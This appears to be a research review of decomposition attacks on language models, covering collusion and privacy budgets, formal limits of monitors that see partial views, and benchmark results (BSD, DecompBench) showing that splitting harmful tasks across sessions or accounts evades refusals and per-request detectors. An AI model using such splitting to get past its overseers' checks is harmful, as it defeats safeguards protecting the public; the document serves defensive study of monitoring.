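A privacy budget limits what the answers reveal about a person in the database, however many people receive them. If five analysts each have a budget of 1.0 and pool their answers, the combined limit is 5.0. To keep the limit at 1.0 even if the analysts collude, the database owner must make all five share a single budget of 1.0.

*Cookie Monster* (2024), which applies differential privacy to the measurement of online advertising, proves that when parties collude, their privacy budgets add up, and that the sum doubles if they also use each other's public data to choose their questions. *DProvDB* (2023) describes a database system that limits both the privacy loss to each analyst and the total loss if all of them collude. The analysts are legally required not to share answers, but the second limit still protects people if they do.

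*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* considers a service in which a language model answers questions from a shared collection of documents. The provider promises a limit on how much information leaks to each account. If k accounts collude, the leakage grows roughly in proportion to √k, so a hundred accounts can together learn about ten times the limit. The promise therefore doesn't hold for anyone with more than one account.

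*Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which any group of analysts who pool their results should learn no more than the largest single budget among them allows. This is possible if the results overlap. In the simplest case, every analyst receives the same noisy answer, so pooling reveals nothing new. This solution doesn't suit a split-up task, because each of the attacker's accounts receives a different answer that adds something the others lack.

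The budget should apply to each party that pools answers, rather than to each account. Sun and colleagues call such a party an "access coalition" in their work on language models. A provider that can't identify coalitions could make all its users share one budget, but honest users would soon exhaust it.

### Leakage from a language model

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to language models. They consider an "inferential adversary", who succeeds by becoming more confident of a harmful answer, even if every output was acceptable. Most safety tests instead measure whether an attacker can make the model produce a forbidden output. They compare filters on single outputs to early privacy methods that removed names from a dataset. Those methods failed because combinations of the remaining facts could still identify people.

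Let A be the set of harmful answers to some question. Let p(a) be the attacker's confidence in answer a beforehand, and p(a | h) the confidence after a series h of questions and replies. The leakage is

the sum, over every a in A, of p(a | h) × log [p(a | h) / p(a)].

The logarithm measures the relative change in confidence, and the factor before it gives more weight to answers the attacker ends up confident in. If confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 2.0, using natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, which is also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only about 0.02. The sum includes only harmful answers, so becoming certain of a harmless one adds nothing to the leakage.

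Glukhov and colleagues then average the leakage over the model's possible replies, and look for the worst case over all sets of k questions and a chosen range of attackers. Checking every set is impractical, so they ask what a limit of ε on each single reply would guarantee for k replies together. Since an attacker can open independent context windows, they assume that the mechanism enforcing the limit can't see earlier replies. They prove that

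leakage from k replies ≤ kε + D₂ + … + D_k,

where D_j measures how strongly reply j depends on the earlier replies, given the answer to the harmful question. The first term is the same sum as in differential privacy. The others are zero if, given that answer, the replies are deterministic or independent of each other.

These extra terms can be large. Suppose the harmful answer is a single bit s. One session gives the attacker a random bit r, and another reveals whether s and r are equal. Neither reply alone reveals anything about s, so ε can be zero, and kε is then zero as well. Together the two replies reveal s completely, and the whole leak comes from D₂. A language model is unlikely to produce such a pair by accident, but the example shows that even a perfect limit on single replies guarantees nothing about the total unless someone can also limit how the replies depend on each other.

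### The price in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe one mechanism that enforces the limit. It returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty string. If w is the most any single reply could leak, then t = ε/w is low enough to meet the limit (or t = 1 if w is already below ε). Because an empty string is useless, the mechanism multiplies the model's usefulness by t.

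Suppose w = 1 and a provider wants to limit leakage over twenty replies to 0.5. Even if all the D terms are zero, ε must be 0.5/20 = 0.025, and honest users would receive a real reply only once in forty attempts. The provider could apply the mechanism only to sensitive requests, but the fragments of a split-up task may not look sensitive.

A mechanism with access to the earlier replies might do much better, because it could answer normally while the total was low and refuse only as the total approached 0.5, much as a database owner keeps to a privacy budget. Someone who asked one or two questions would then notice nothing. This supports judging requests together, although the provider would have to know which requests belong to the same attacker and estimate what the replies reveal.

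Some of the cost would remain. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every mechanism that restricts leakage from a reply to ε. What an honest user learns from that reply is at most ε plus two other quantities:

1. how uncertain the honest user's answer would still be to someone who knew the attacker's answer;
2. how much the reply tells the attacker about harmless answers.

If a chemistry student and a poisoner need the same fact, the first quantity is zero, and the student can learn little more than ε unless the second quantity is large. If the student's question is unrelated to the poisoner's, the first quantity can be large, and the theorem allows a useful reply.

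### Where the analogy weakens

The owner of a payroll database knows what to protect, because the salaries are in a column. Differential privacy doesn't require the owner to choose, since it protects every record equally. But Glukhov and colleagues' definition needs a set of harmful answers for each harmful question, and no such list exists for harmful knowledge in general. Their experiments measured leakage using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, so the correct answer was one of a few options. For a malware request, the set would contain every text that includes working malware, and nobody could write them all down.

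Adding noise also works better for a database than for a language model's answers. The total pay of 200 people depends only slightly on any one person's pay, so the database's owner can often add enough noise to hide each person's pay and still publish a useful total. This doesn't work for a language model's explanation of a chemical reaction, because the details that help the poisoner may be exactly those that the student needs, and random errors would make the explanation wrong for both.

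The provider of a language model is also rarely the only source of the knowledge an attacker needs. Much of it is in textbooks or available from other models, and an attacker who already has most of the pieces may need only one reply. Differential privacy's guarantee still holds against such an attacker, but Glukhov and colleagues' limit covers only attackers whose prior beliefs fall within the range the provider considered. Ashby and colleagues note that many database researchers assumed attackers would use only information from the database, whereas real attackers also use common knowledge and expertise.

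Finally, some attackers want the model to do work for them more than they want knowledge. For example, someone may know exactly what a malicious program should do and use the model to save weeks of programming. Leakage measures changes in belief, so it describes this kind of help poorly. Sun and colleagues' store of completed operations describes it better, but a monitor can check that store only if someone has already listed the operations that the harmful task requires.

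## What a monitor with a partial view can decide

An attacker who splits up a task collects facts, pieces of code or finished steps that matter only in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this kind of collecting. The paper is about AI agents that use software tools, but its central argument applies equally to answers from several sessions.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

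In Spera's model, each capability is a node in a diagram. A rule adds every capability in a set T once someone has every capability in a set S. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains every capability that someone starting with A can eventually get. One finds it by applying every rule whose inputs are available, adding the outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears.

In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, an agent starts with two capabilities: interpreting the traveller's request and looking up the traveller's profile. Under the rules, it can gain ten more capabilities from these two. The last is a discounted package, which requires a booked flight, a booked hotel and an insurance quote.

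Now suppose that some capabilities are forbidden. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them. Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the proof needs only three nodes, u₁, u₂ and f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f, and f is forbidden. Then

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe;
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

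This can happen only if some rule needs more than one input. If every rule had a single input, a chain of rules would lead from one starting capability to f, and whichever set contained that capability would already be unsafe.

When a task is split across two sessions, u₁ and u₂ are the sessions' answers and f is the finished task. The theorem fits such tasks better than the information-flow results do, because it doesn't require the sessions to exchange messages.

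Spera presents this as the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional in such systems, but acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known. Logicians knew it from rules of the form "if p and q, then r", and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine minor privileges into a dangerous one. The theorem also adds little to the definition of a split-up task, in which the requests accomplish h together and none does so alone. The model is more useful for calculation, because once someone has written down the rules and the forbidden capabilities, a computer can quickly work out what any collection of answers makes possible.

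Spera examined 900 tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one such joint dependency in 383 of them, or 42.6 percent. The rate was 47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench. Spera acknowledges that the automatic rule used to identify dependencies in ToolBench may have systematically overcounted or undercounted them.

These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful tasks an attacker could split. It suggests that useful work often depends on several things at once. Harmful work probably does too, but a monitor can't treat this dependence as suspicious in itself, because ordinary work often has it.

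### Two mistakes that leave the theorem standing

Spera also claims that capabilities have diminishing returns. Under Theorem 8.4, the number of nodes that a set of new capabilities adds to the closure is submodular, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it.

The three-node example contradicts this. u₁ and u₂ each add one node to an empty collection on their own, but together they add three. So u₂ adds two nodes, rather than one, when the collection already contains u₁. Returns increase here because of the same joint rule that makes the main theorem true.

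The paper uses submodularity to justify a greedy method, which at each step adds the capability with the largest immediate gain. Spera says this always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain. Without submodularity the proof fails, and a slightly larger example shows that the guarantee is also false. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together unlock ten further capabilities, while w₁ and w₂ each unlock one on their own. If only two capabilities may be added, the greedy method picks w₁ and w₂, for a gain of 4, counting the two added. The best choice is u₁ and u₂, for a gain of 12. An auditor who used the greedy method to look for dangerous additions would miss the pairs that the paper warns about.

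A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. To check whether a set is of this kind, one can compute the closure of the whole set, then the closure without each member in turn. This method is fast, taking thirteen quick computations for a set of twelve. Spera claims in another theorem that the problem is coNP-complete, but that would mean no fast method exists unless P = NP.

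Listing *all* the minimal unsafe sets can be slow because there may be so many. If a harmful task has twenty steps and there are two ways to do each, there are at least 2²⁰ (more than a million) minimal unsafe sets. A provider would therefore do better to store the rules than a list of forbidden combinations.

The main theorem depends on neither claim. But it concerns what a collection of answers makes possible, and a guardrail may see only part of that collection.

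### What separate checks must allow

Suppose a harmful task needs two fragments, a and b, and honest users sometimes ask for one or the other. The attacker asks for a in one session and b in another. Each session has its own check, which decides based only on that session's contents.

| Session 1 | Session 2 | What the provider wants |
|---|---|---|
| a | something unrelated | allow a |
| something unrelated | b | allow b |
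| a | b | block at least one |

The honest user in the first row can be served only if the check on session 1 allows a, and the one in the second row only if the check on session 2 allows b. In the third row, session 1 looks exactly as it did in the first row and session 2 exactly as it did in the second, so both checks allow their fragments and the attacker completes the task.

Even a perfect classifier would fail, because no pair of separate checks can meet all three of the provider's requirements. The provider must either refuse some honest requests or let the decision in one session depend on the other.

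Refusing requests at random helps a little. If each check refuses one in ten requests for these fragments, an attacker succeeds 81 percent of the time when the task needs two fragments and 28 percent when it needs twelve (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). If the attacker can retry each refused request once and the decisions are independent, the success rate for twelve fragments rises to 89 percent. Honest users would also have one in ten of these requests refused.

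### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a system's steps and stopping the system just before a violation. He showed that they must all be safety properties in the formal sense, for these reasons:

- The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the policy must judge each run separately. Information-flow policies fail here, as McLean had shown, because they depend on what else the system could have done.
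- The monitor can't see the future. If a run would break the policy by ending now, the monitor must stop it, even if later steps would have put things right.
- The monitor must be able to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples is a policy that no program may send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops any attempt to send.

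The requirement that no account ever receives everything h needs also has this form. If h needs a, b and c, the monitor refuses b only to an account that already has a and c. This policy is much less restrictive than banning b for everyone, but the monitor must see all the account's sessions and recognise every answer that supplies a, b or c.

Schneider emphasises this last condition. In the file example, the programmer has to identify every way a program could send a message, including obscure ones, or the monitor will enforce a different policy from the one intended. That is laborious but possible for file operations, whereas nobody can list every text that could serve as fragment a.

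The monitor also needs enough control to prevent the violation. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Breaking it is a well-defined bad event, but no monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Similarly, a provider can't stop an attacker from combining answers the model has already given, so it must refuse to provide the last missing fragment.

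*Tether* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents that run commands on a computer. It tracks how information moves from sources to destinations, so one rule can cover a chain of actions of any length. For example, it can block network access after an agent has read a sensitive file. The monitor can observe the effects of the agent's actions, including network calls made from inside a script, but combining the answers from two sessions has no effect that the monitor can observe.

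Schneider also showed that several monitors running side by side enforce all of their separate policies and nothing more. This is convenient when each rule concerns events on a single machine, because that machine can enforce it alone. But in Schneider's example, the rule is that no message may be sent after a file has been read, and programs read files on one machine and send messages from another, each with its own monitor. Either event is harmless without the other, so each monitor must allow its own. A message can therefore leave after a file has been read, as in the argument about fragments a and b.

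*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) classes the guardrails on LLM agents as Schneider-style monitors, which judge each run on its own. It concludes that they can't enforce an agent's purpose, because it treats purpose as a matter of information flow, which depends on how different possible runs relate to each other. Even a monitor that saw every session would have this limit. The limit matters less for a split-up task if the provider can define the harm as a list of answers that no account may collect, since a monitor can check that list within a single run.

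### When local supervisors are enough

Control engineers have studied a similar problem in factories and communication networks, where several supervisors each see and control only part of a system. Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, found that such supervisors can enforce a rule about the whole system if and only if the rule is co-observable and is never broken by events that nobody can prevent.

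*Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) expresses co-observability in terms of knowledge. Whenever the next event would break the rule, at least one supervisor that can prevent it must know from its own observations that the event is illegal. If no such supervisor knows this, the event goes ahead. Most guardrails also default to allowing whatever they have no reason to refuse.

Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, give the exact definition. For an event σ that both supervisors can prevent, and a rule that every legal run obeys from its first event onwards, it says the following. Let s be a legal sequence of events after which σ could happen. Suppose that

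- s looks to supervisor 1 like another sequence s′, after which σ is legal, and
- s looks to supervisor 2 like another sequence s″, after which σ is legal.

Then σ must also be legal after s. If only one supervisor can prevent σ, only that supervisor's view counts.

The two-fragment task fails this test. The legal sequences are "nothing", "a alone" and "b alone", so b would break the rule after a. Only the supervisor of session 2 can prevent b, but it has seen nothing so far and cannot distinguish this case from one where nobody has asked for a and b is legal. By Rudie and Wonham's theorem, no pair of separate supervisors can allow every legal sequence and prevent all others.

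Separate supervisors suffice for some tasks. If no honest user needed b, the supervisor of session 2 could always refuse it, and the condition would hold. Rudie and Willems also consider designers who will accept any behaviour between a required minimum and a permitted maximum. A provider willing to refuse b even to honest users might choose a minimum that leaves it out, and separate checks would then be enough. The impossibility applies only when every fragment has honest uses that the provider insists on serving.

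Communication between supervisors can also solve the problem. Ricker and Rudie point out that supervisors without enough information individually may have enough if they pool it. Komenda and Masopust write in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some control problems have no solution without communication. If each session's supervisor could see requests for the other fragment, the one that received the second request could recognise it as illegal.

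### Separate views and a shared blind spot

Pooling observations doesn't always help. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) explains when it does. In its example, a legal run repeats the pair ab any number of times, while an illegal run has extra b's at the end. One observer sees only the a's and the other sees only the b's.

In the illegal run abb, the first observer sees one a, which fits the legal run ab, and the second sees two b's, which fit the legal run abab. Neither can tell that the run is illegal. Someone who receives both reports can, because they show one a and two b's, and every legal run has equal numbers of each.

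Each observer's report was consistent with a legal run, but the two runs were different, and pooling the reports ruled out both. Tripakis and Rudie show that pooling fails only if a *single* legal run looks the same as the illegal one to every observer. Pooling works when a user requests fragment a in one session and fragment b in another session of the same account. Each session alone is consistent with the user asking for only one fragment, but the combined record shows requests for both.

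When the fragments come from different accounts, there may be an innocent explanation for all of them. Sun and colleagues compare two worlds in which a service receives the same requests, from the same accounts, in the same order. In one, a single attacker controls the accounts and combines the answers, while in the other, the accounts belong to separate people who never share anything. Any monitor that works only from this traffic makes the same decisions in both worlds, even if it sees every request the service receives. So the formal results support a monitor with a complete view only if that view includes who ends up with the answers.

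Better analysis of the same traffic can't distinguish the two worlds either. Sun and colleagues prove this for the model's draft answers, classifier scores and anything else the service computes from the requests. Such signals can help a monitor recognise what a request would contribute to a harmful task, but they can't show where the answer will go, because their values are the same in both worlds.

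Sun and colleagues also calculate the cost of protection in the worst case, where an attacker's request looks no different from honest requests for the same thing. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt at a single task, and d is the number of honest requests for the fragment that honest users want least often. If the service is willing to refuse B honest requests on average, the lowest success rate it can achieve is

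1 − B/d, or zero if B is at least d.

With d = 10, for example, the service must refuse five honest requests on average to halve the attacker's chances, and all ten to reduce them to zero. Its best strategy is to toss a coin in advance to decide whether to refuse everyone who asks for that one fragment. It cannot do better by using the records differently, even if it knows exactly what each request would contribute.

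The service can refuse far fewer honest requests if honest users and attackers use accounts differently. Suppose honest users who need a certain fragment keep returning under the same accounts, while the attacker always uses a new one. The service can then block the fragment for new accounts and allow it for familiar ones. However, Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying and learn from each refusal what gets through. The service never finds out whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an honest user.

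### From certainty to odds

The results so far are about whether a monitor can be *sure*. In practice a provider may act on a strong suspicion, so how much a fragment reveals also matters.

A partial view sometimes reveals nothing. A one-time pad splits a message into two halves that each look random, so neither reveals anything without the other. The two replies that together gave away a secret bit worked the same way.

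Fragments of real tasks are rarely so uninformative. An attacker's request may be one that honest users also make, but perhaps attackers make it more often. Let the likelihood ratio of a fragment be how many times likelier it is to come from an attacker than from an honest user. By Bayes' rule, if the fragments are independent of each other once we know which kind of user sent them,

odds after n fragments = odds before × ratio₁ × … × ratioₙ.

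Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, so the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that each fragment has a ratio of 2 and that the monitor has linked all the fragments to the same user.

| Linked fragments | Odds that the user is an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 to 9,999 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 64 to 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,096 to 9,999 | 29% |

The best argument for judging fragments together is that evidence far too weak to act on can become substantial when it accumulates. A monitor that refused a single fragment would be wrong about 4,999 times in 5,000. Twelve fragments, each no more informative than the first, raise the probability that the task is harmful to 29 percent.

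Even at 29 percent, about seven in ten of the users who reach this point are honest. The provider would therefore have poor grounds for closing accounts, but a human reviewer could use a list in which about three in ten users were real attackers.

When to refuse also depends on how serious the harm is. Suppose that letting an attack through is L times as bad as wrongly refusing an honest user, and that a refusal would stop the attack. Refusing is then worthwhile once the odds of an attack are better than 1 to L. If L is 100, the provider should refuse after seven fragments, when the odds are about 1 to 78. If L is more than about 5,000, it should refuse the first fragment. For the most catastrophic harms, a strict check on single requests can therefore make sense even though nearly everyone it stops is innocent.

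### When evidence doesn't multiply

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fragments are independent, and that assumption can be badly wrong. An honest user's requests tend to be related because they come from the same job or project. For example, a security engineer who asks for one piece of a hacking tool is likely to ask for others.

Suppose that one honest user in a hundred is a specialist who asks for all twelve fragments exactly as an attacker would. Among 10,000 users there are then one attacker and about 100 such specialists. The monitor cannot tell them apart by linking more of these fragments, so the probability that a user it flags is an attacker can never exceed about 1 percent. The 29 percent in the table was possible only because the calculation left these specialists out. Sun and colleagues cite older research on detecting intruders in computer networks to make the same general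 point, that how well detection works depends on how rare attacks are and how much they resemble normal traffic.

Dependence between requests can also help the monitor. Two requests may each be common among honest users even though hardly any honest user makes both. Seeing them together is then much stronger evidence than the product of their separate likelihood ratios.

The one-time pad is the extreme case, because each half has a ratio of exactly 1. The product is also 1, so a monitor that scores each request separately and then combines the scores would learn nothing even from seeing both halves, though it could read the message if it put the halves together. Keeping a running score for each user is therefore a weaker safeguard than examining the user's answers together, although both need the same records.

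### Which fragments belong together

The odds in the table also assume the monitor has linked every fragment to one user. If the attacker splits the twelve fragments equally between two accounts that the provider can't connect, the odds for each account reach only 0.6 percent. With twelve accounts, the odds for each stay at 0.02 percent, the same as if nobody kept records.

Uncertain links between fragments and a user also weaken the evidence. Suppose each of the twelve fragments has a 50 percent chance of coming from the suspected user and otherwise comes from an unrelated honest person. Each fragment's ratio then falls from 2 to 1.5, halfway to 1, which would mean no evidence. After twelve fragments, the probability is about 1.3 percent instead of 29 percent.

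A provider can't avoid the problem by treating all its users as one person. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day, that a harmful task requires six different answers, and that honest users ask for each answer once in every thousand requests. Honest users will then receive about a thousand copies of each answer a day, which can be combined into 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, complete sets. A monitor that pooled everyone's answers would almost certainly find the task complete within an hour, even with no attacker present.

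*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the monitor's job into two steps. The monitor first retrieves the earlier requests that belong with the current one, then classifies them all as a group. Searches for related text usually look for similar meaning, but the parts of a task often have little in common on the surface. In the paper's harmless example, someone working on a robotics project asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. A search based on similar meaning would match the battery question with other questions about batteries. Liao and colleagues instead train a retrieval model to find requests that serve the same objective.

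Even a model that did this perfectly would not solve the problem that Sun and colleagues identified. It would also return questions from two strangers building separate robots, one asking about the battery and the other about the motors, who never saw each other's answers.

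## Experiments on checks that see one request at a time

A check that judges each request alone has to pass any fragment that honest users also need. Experiments are needed to show how much this helps an attacker, because the fragments might still reveal the goal, or the combined answers might be of little use. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) first argued that attackers can misuse safe models together. They found that Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Llama 2 70B jointly produced deliberately vulnerable code in 43 percent of attempts, compared with about 3 percent at most for either model alone.

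### Questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong

The most detailed test since then is Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), published in 2025 and revised in April 2026. The attacker in BSD has a weak model without guardrails, such as an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) trained not to refuse, and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers each fragment in a fresh session, and the weak model works out a final answer from the replies. The strong model's provider sees only the fragments, but BSD assumes the provider can link all requests from one user.

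BSD measures misuse by uplift:

uplift = attacker's success with the strong model's help − success with the weak model alone.

To measure this, the designers needed questions that strong models refuse and the weak model can't answer, but such questions turned out to be rare. Strong models don't refuse difficult mathematics problems, and weak models can handle the standard requests that researchers use to test jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse). Even WMDP, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, is unsuitable because frontier models almost never refuse its questions.

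The designers therefore had GPT-4.1 write new biology questions, using WMDP's as a starting point, and kept a question only if

- models agreed on the correct answer,
- frontier models consistently refused it, and
- the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did no better than chance on such questions.

A first round of 3,000 candidate questions yielded 15. A second round of 2,000, on ten topics that the first had missed, yielded 26, and a third round of 2,500 yielded 16. The designers then removed the seven most similar questions, which left 50 of the 7,500 candidates.

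### What the attacker gained

The table shows how often the attacker got the right answer. A refusal counts as a failure. The last column subtracts 30 percentage points, roughly the weak model's score when it also answered the fragments itself (the range was 28 to 33 percent).

| Strong model | Asked directly | Asked in fragments | Gain from splitting | Approximate uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 44 points | 15 points |
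| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 39 points | 12 points |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% | 4 points | 52 points |

Splitting helped most with the models that refused most. Suppose a model refuses a share r of direct requests and is right in a share c of the answers it does give, and let s be the attacker's success rate with fragments. Then

gain from splitting = s − (1 − r) × c.

If the model refuses nearly everything, the second term is close to zero and the gain is close to s. If it refuses nothing, the gain is s − c, which can easily be negative because the weak model may choose poor fragments or misunderstand the replies. This happened with the WMDP questions, where splitting a question made the result worse when the strong model was willing to answer it directly. The same explanation fits fifteen cybersecurity questions that the designers made in the same way. Models refused these less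 often, and splitting them gained less.

A model can help an attacker a lot even when splitting adds little. o3-mini gave the attacker by far the most help, but splitting hardly mattered because the model gave nearly all of that help to anyone who asked directly. With GPT-5, a direct request got the attacker almost nothing, and even with fragments the attacker did only about 15 points better than with the weak model alone. The 44-point gain from splitting measures how much protection GPT-5's refusals lost when the question was in pieces. It overstates GPT-5's contribution, since an attacker who guessed at random among four options would score 25 percent.

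The direct scores also depend partly on how the questions were chosen, because the designers kept questions that frontier models refuse. GPT-5's near-zero score is a baseline for measuring the effect of splitting, but it doesn't show that the model refuses nearly all harmful questions.

The uplift also depends on the attacker's own model. Another test replaced Qwen2.5-7B with near-frontier open-weight models. With GPT-5 answering the fragments, Qwen2.5-72B improved from 68 to 78 percent, while Qwen3-235B stayed at 73 percent. Llama-3.1-405B improved from 34 to 71 percent, but it started low partly because it refused many of the questions, and an attacker could train those refusals away. Gemini 2.5 raised scores more than GPT-5 did, by between 12 and 47 points.

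As open-weight models improve, an attacker has less to gain from a guarded model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, and concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive alternatives are freely available. That weakens the case for any guardrail, including one that judges fragments together. BSD's designers reply that a guarded model can still be useful to an attacker if it runs much faster, has better tools or is good at different things.

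### How suspicious the fragments looked

BSD also measures how easily a detector can pick out the attacker's requests. The designers treated fragments of the refused BSD questions as unsafe and fragments of WMDP questions, which frontier models answer, as safe. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random unsafe request as more suspicious than a random safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

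| Detector, judging one request at a time | Jailbreaks | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a ready-made guard model | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The same model after training on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The fragments were harder to detect both before and after training, even though the training examples came from the same weak model that wrote the test fragments. Inside another model, Llama-3-8B, the fragments produced activity similar to that for questions models answer, while the activity for jailbreaks was closer to that for questions models refuse. Splitting also got more correct answers than the jailbreaks that the designers tried when each method could call the strong model only twelve times. Jailbroken models often give vague or wrong answers, but answering a fragment should not cause this problem.

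An AUC of 0.76 is well above chance, so many fragments carried some sign of where they came from. Some of that signal may reflect incidental differences between the two sets of questions, but part of it is probably real evidence that is weak in a single request and becomes useful when a monitor adds it up over many.

### Adding up one user's requests

The designers tested monitors that keep a record of each user. A simple monitor that read only a user's latest requests worked when about half of those requests were harmful but failed when harmful requests were rare. A better monitor scored every request separately, then gave the thirty that looked worst to a language model, which judged the user as a whole.

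The benefit of judging requests together depended on the model. For the specially trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 on single requests to 0.79 when it saw a user's thirty worst requests together. For Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model presumably gained more because recognising a task from its parts takes more reasoning than recognising a suspicious sentence.

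Both kinds of check raised many false alarms. The designers set each to catch 90 percent of the harmful cases and measured its precision, the share of its flags that were correct. When one request in ten was harmful, single-request checks had a precision of 16 percent. At one in a thousand, their precision was 0.3 percent, while the monitor with a record of the worst thirty still had 14 percent. The paper lists a "false-positive rate" of 81 to 87 percent for the monitor with a record, but in every row this equals one minus the precision. It therefore appears to be the share of flags that were wrong rather than the share of innocent users who were flagged. Precision also depends on the proportion of attackers in the sample, which would probably be much smaller on a real service.

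This monitor still begins by judging requests one at a time. A fragment gets into the worst thirty only if it looks somewhat suspicious by itself, so the monitor would tend to miss a task whose fragments all looked ordinary. It also works only if the attacker uses one account. The designers argue that changing accounts costs money and may look unusual, but Sun and colleagues treat accounts that the service can't connect as part of the realistic threat. Brown and colleagues and the FragBench team both test monitors that try to link scattered requests.

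### Fifty multiple-choice questions

With only fifty questions, a success rate near 45 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The 44-point gain for GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but the 4-point gain for o3-mini could easily be. The uplift of about 15 points for GPT-5 is also uncertain, although comparing two methods on the same questions reduces the error somewhat.

The answer key is even less certain. No biologist wrote it, and the designers accepted an answer when models agreed on it. A mistake that the models share would therefore count as correct, and a method that led the weak model to the same mistake would appear to work. Even with a perfect key, picking the right option out of four is much easier than producing a working plan, and the options give the attacker hints that a real task would not.

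Developers have also replaced all three models in the table. BSD is good evidence that splitting got past strong models' refusals in 2025, but its exact percentages are a poor guide to the models people use now.

### Tasks that agents carry out

DecompBench covers newer models and tests their actions instead of their answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the June 2026 paper that introduces it, requires that the subtasks be harmless and that the whole task be too hard for a weak model that has no guardrails. The whole task must also be harmful and need a sequence of dependent steps, so that no single action completes it.

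The benchmark's 253 tasks take place in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. They include financial fraud, data theft and tampering with audit records. The researchers wrote 101 outlines by hand, used software and language models to turn them into full tasks, and then checked the results. They gave each of seven agents every task twice, once as a single request and once as a series of about six fragments. They cleared the conversation after each fragment but left the agent's changes to the simulated company in place.

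| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

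A split task counts as refused if the agent refuses even one of its fragments, so the refusal rate for single fragments was lower still. Between 68 and 97 percent of failures on split tasks came from agent mistakes unrelated to safety, such as sending a badly formed command to a database.

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table, refused more split tasks than the companies' smaller models and completed fewer. Refusals explain only part of the difference in completions. GPT-5.6-sol refused 11 points more than GPT-5-mini and completed 20 points fewer, while Claude Opus 5 refused 8 points more than Claude Haiku 4.5 and completed 25 points fewer. After reading the records of what the agents did, the researchers attributed the failures to overthinking. The results therefore don't establish that newer models are learning to recognise fragments, and the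 researchers ran each of the larger models only once.

Splitting the tasks avoided refusals and apparently also made the work easier for the agents. GPT-5-mini refused 88 percent of the whole tasks and attempted the rest, but completed none. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused relatively little, completed about 21 percent of the whole tasks that it didn't refuse and about 33 percent of the split ones. So some of the increase in completed tasks would probably remain even if agents had no guardrails. In BSD, by contrast, splitting a question that the model was willing to answer made the result worse.

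To check that the tasks were too hard for a weak model, the researchers gave each task undivided to a small Llama model modified not to refuse. It did not refuse any of the tasks but failed to complete any of them, so an attacker with only that model would have needed help.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. On MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark whose tasks were not designed to be split, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller. GPT-5-mini's refusals fell from 46 to 24 percent, and its completions rose from 33 to 49 percent. DecompBench is also unbalanced, since nearly half its tasks concern audit tampering or financial crime. GPT-4o helped write the tasks, divided them into fragments and judged about a quarter of the success criteria, although a human agreed with 91 percent of a sample of its judgments.

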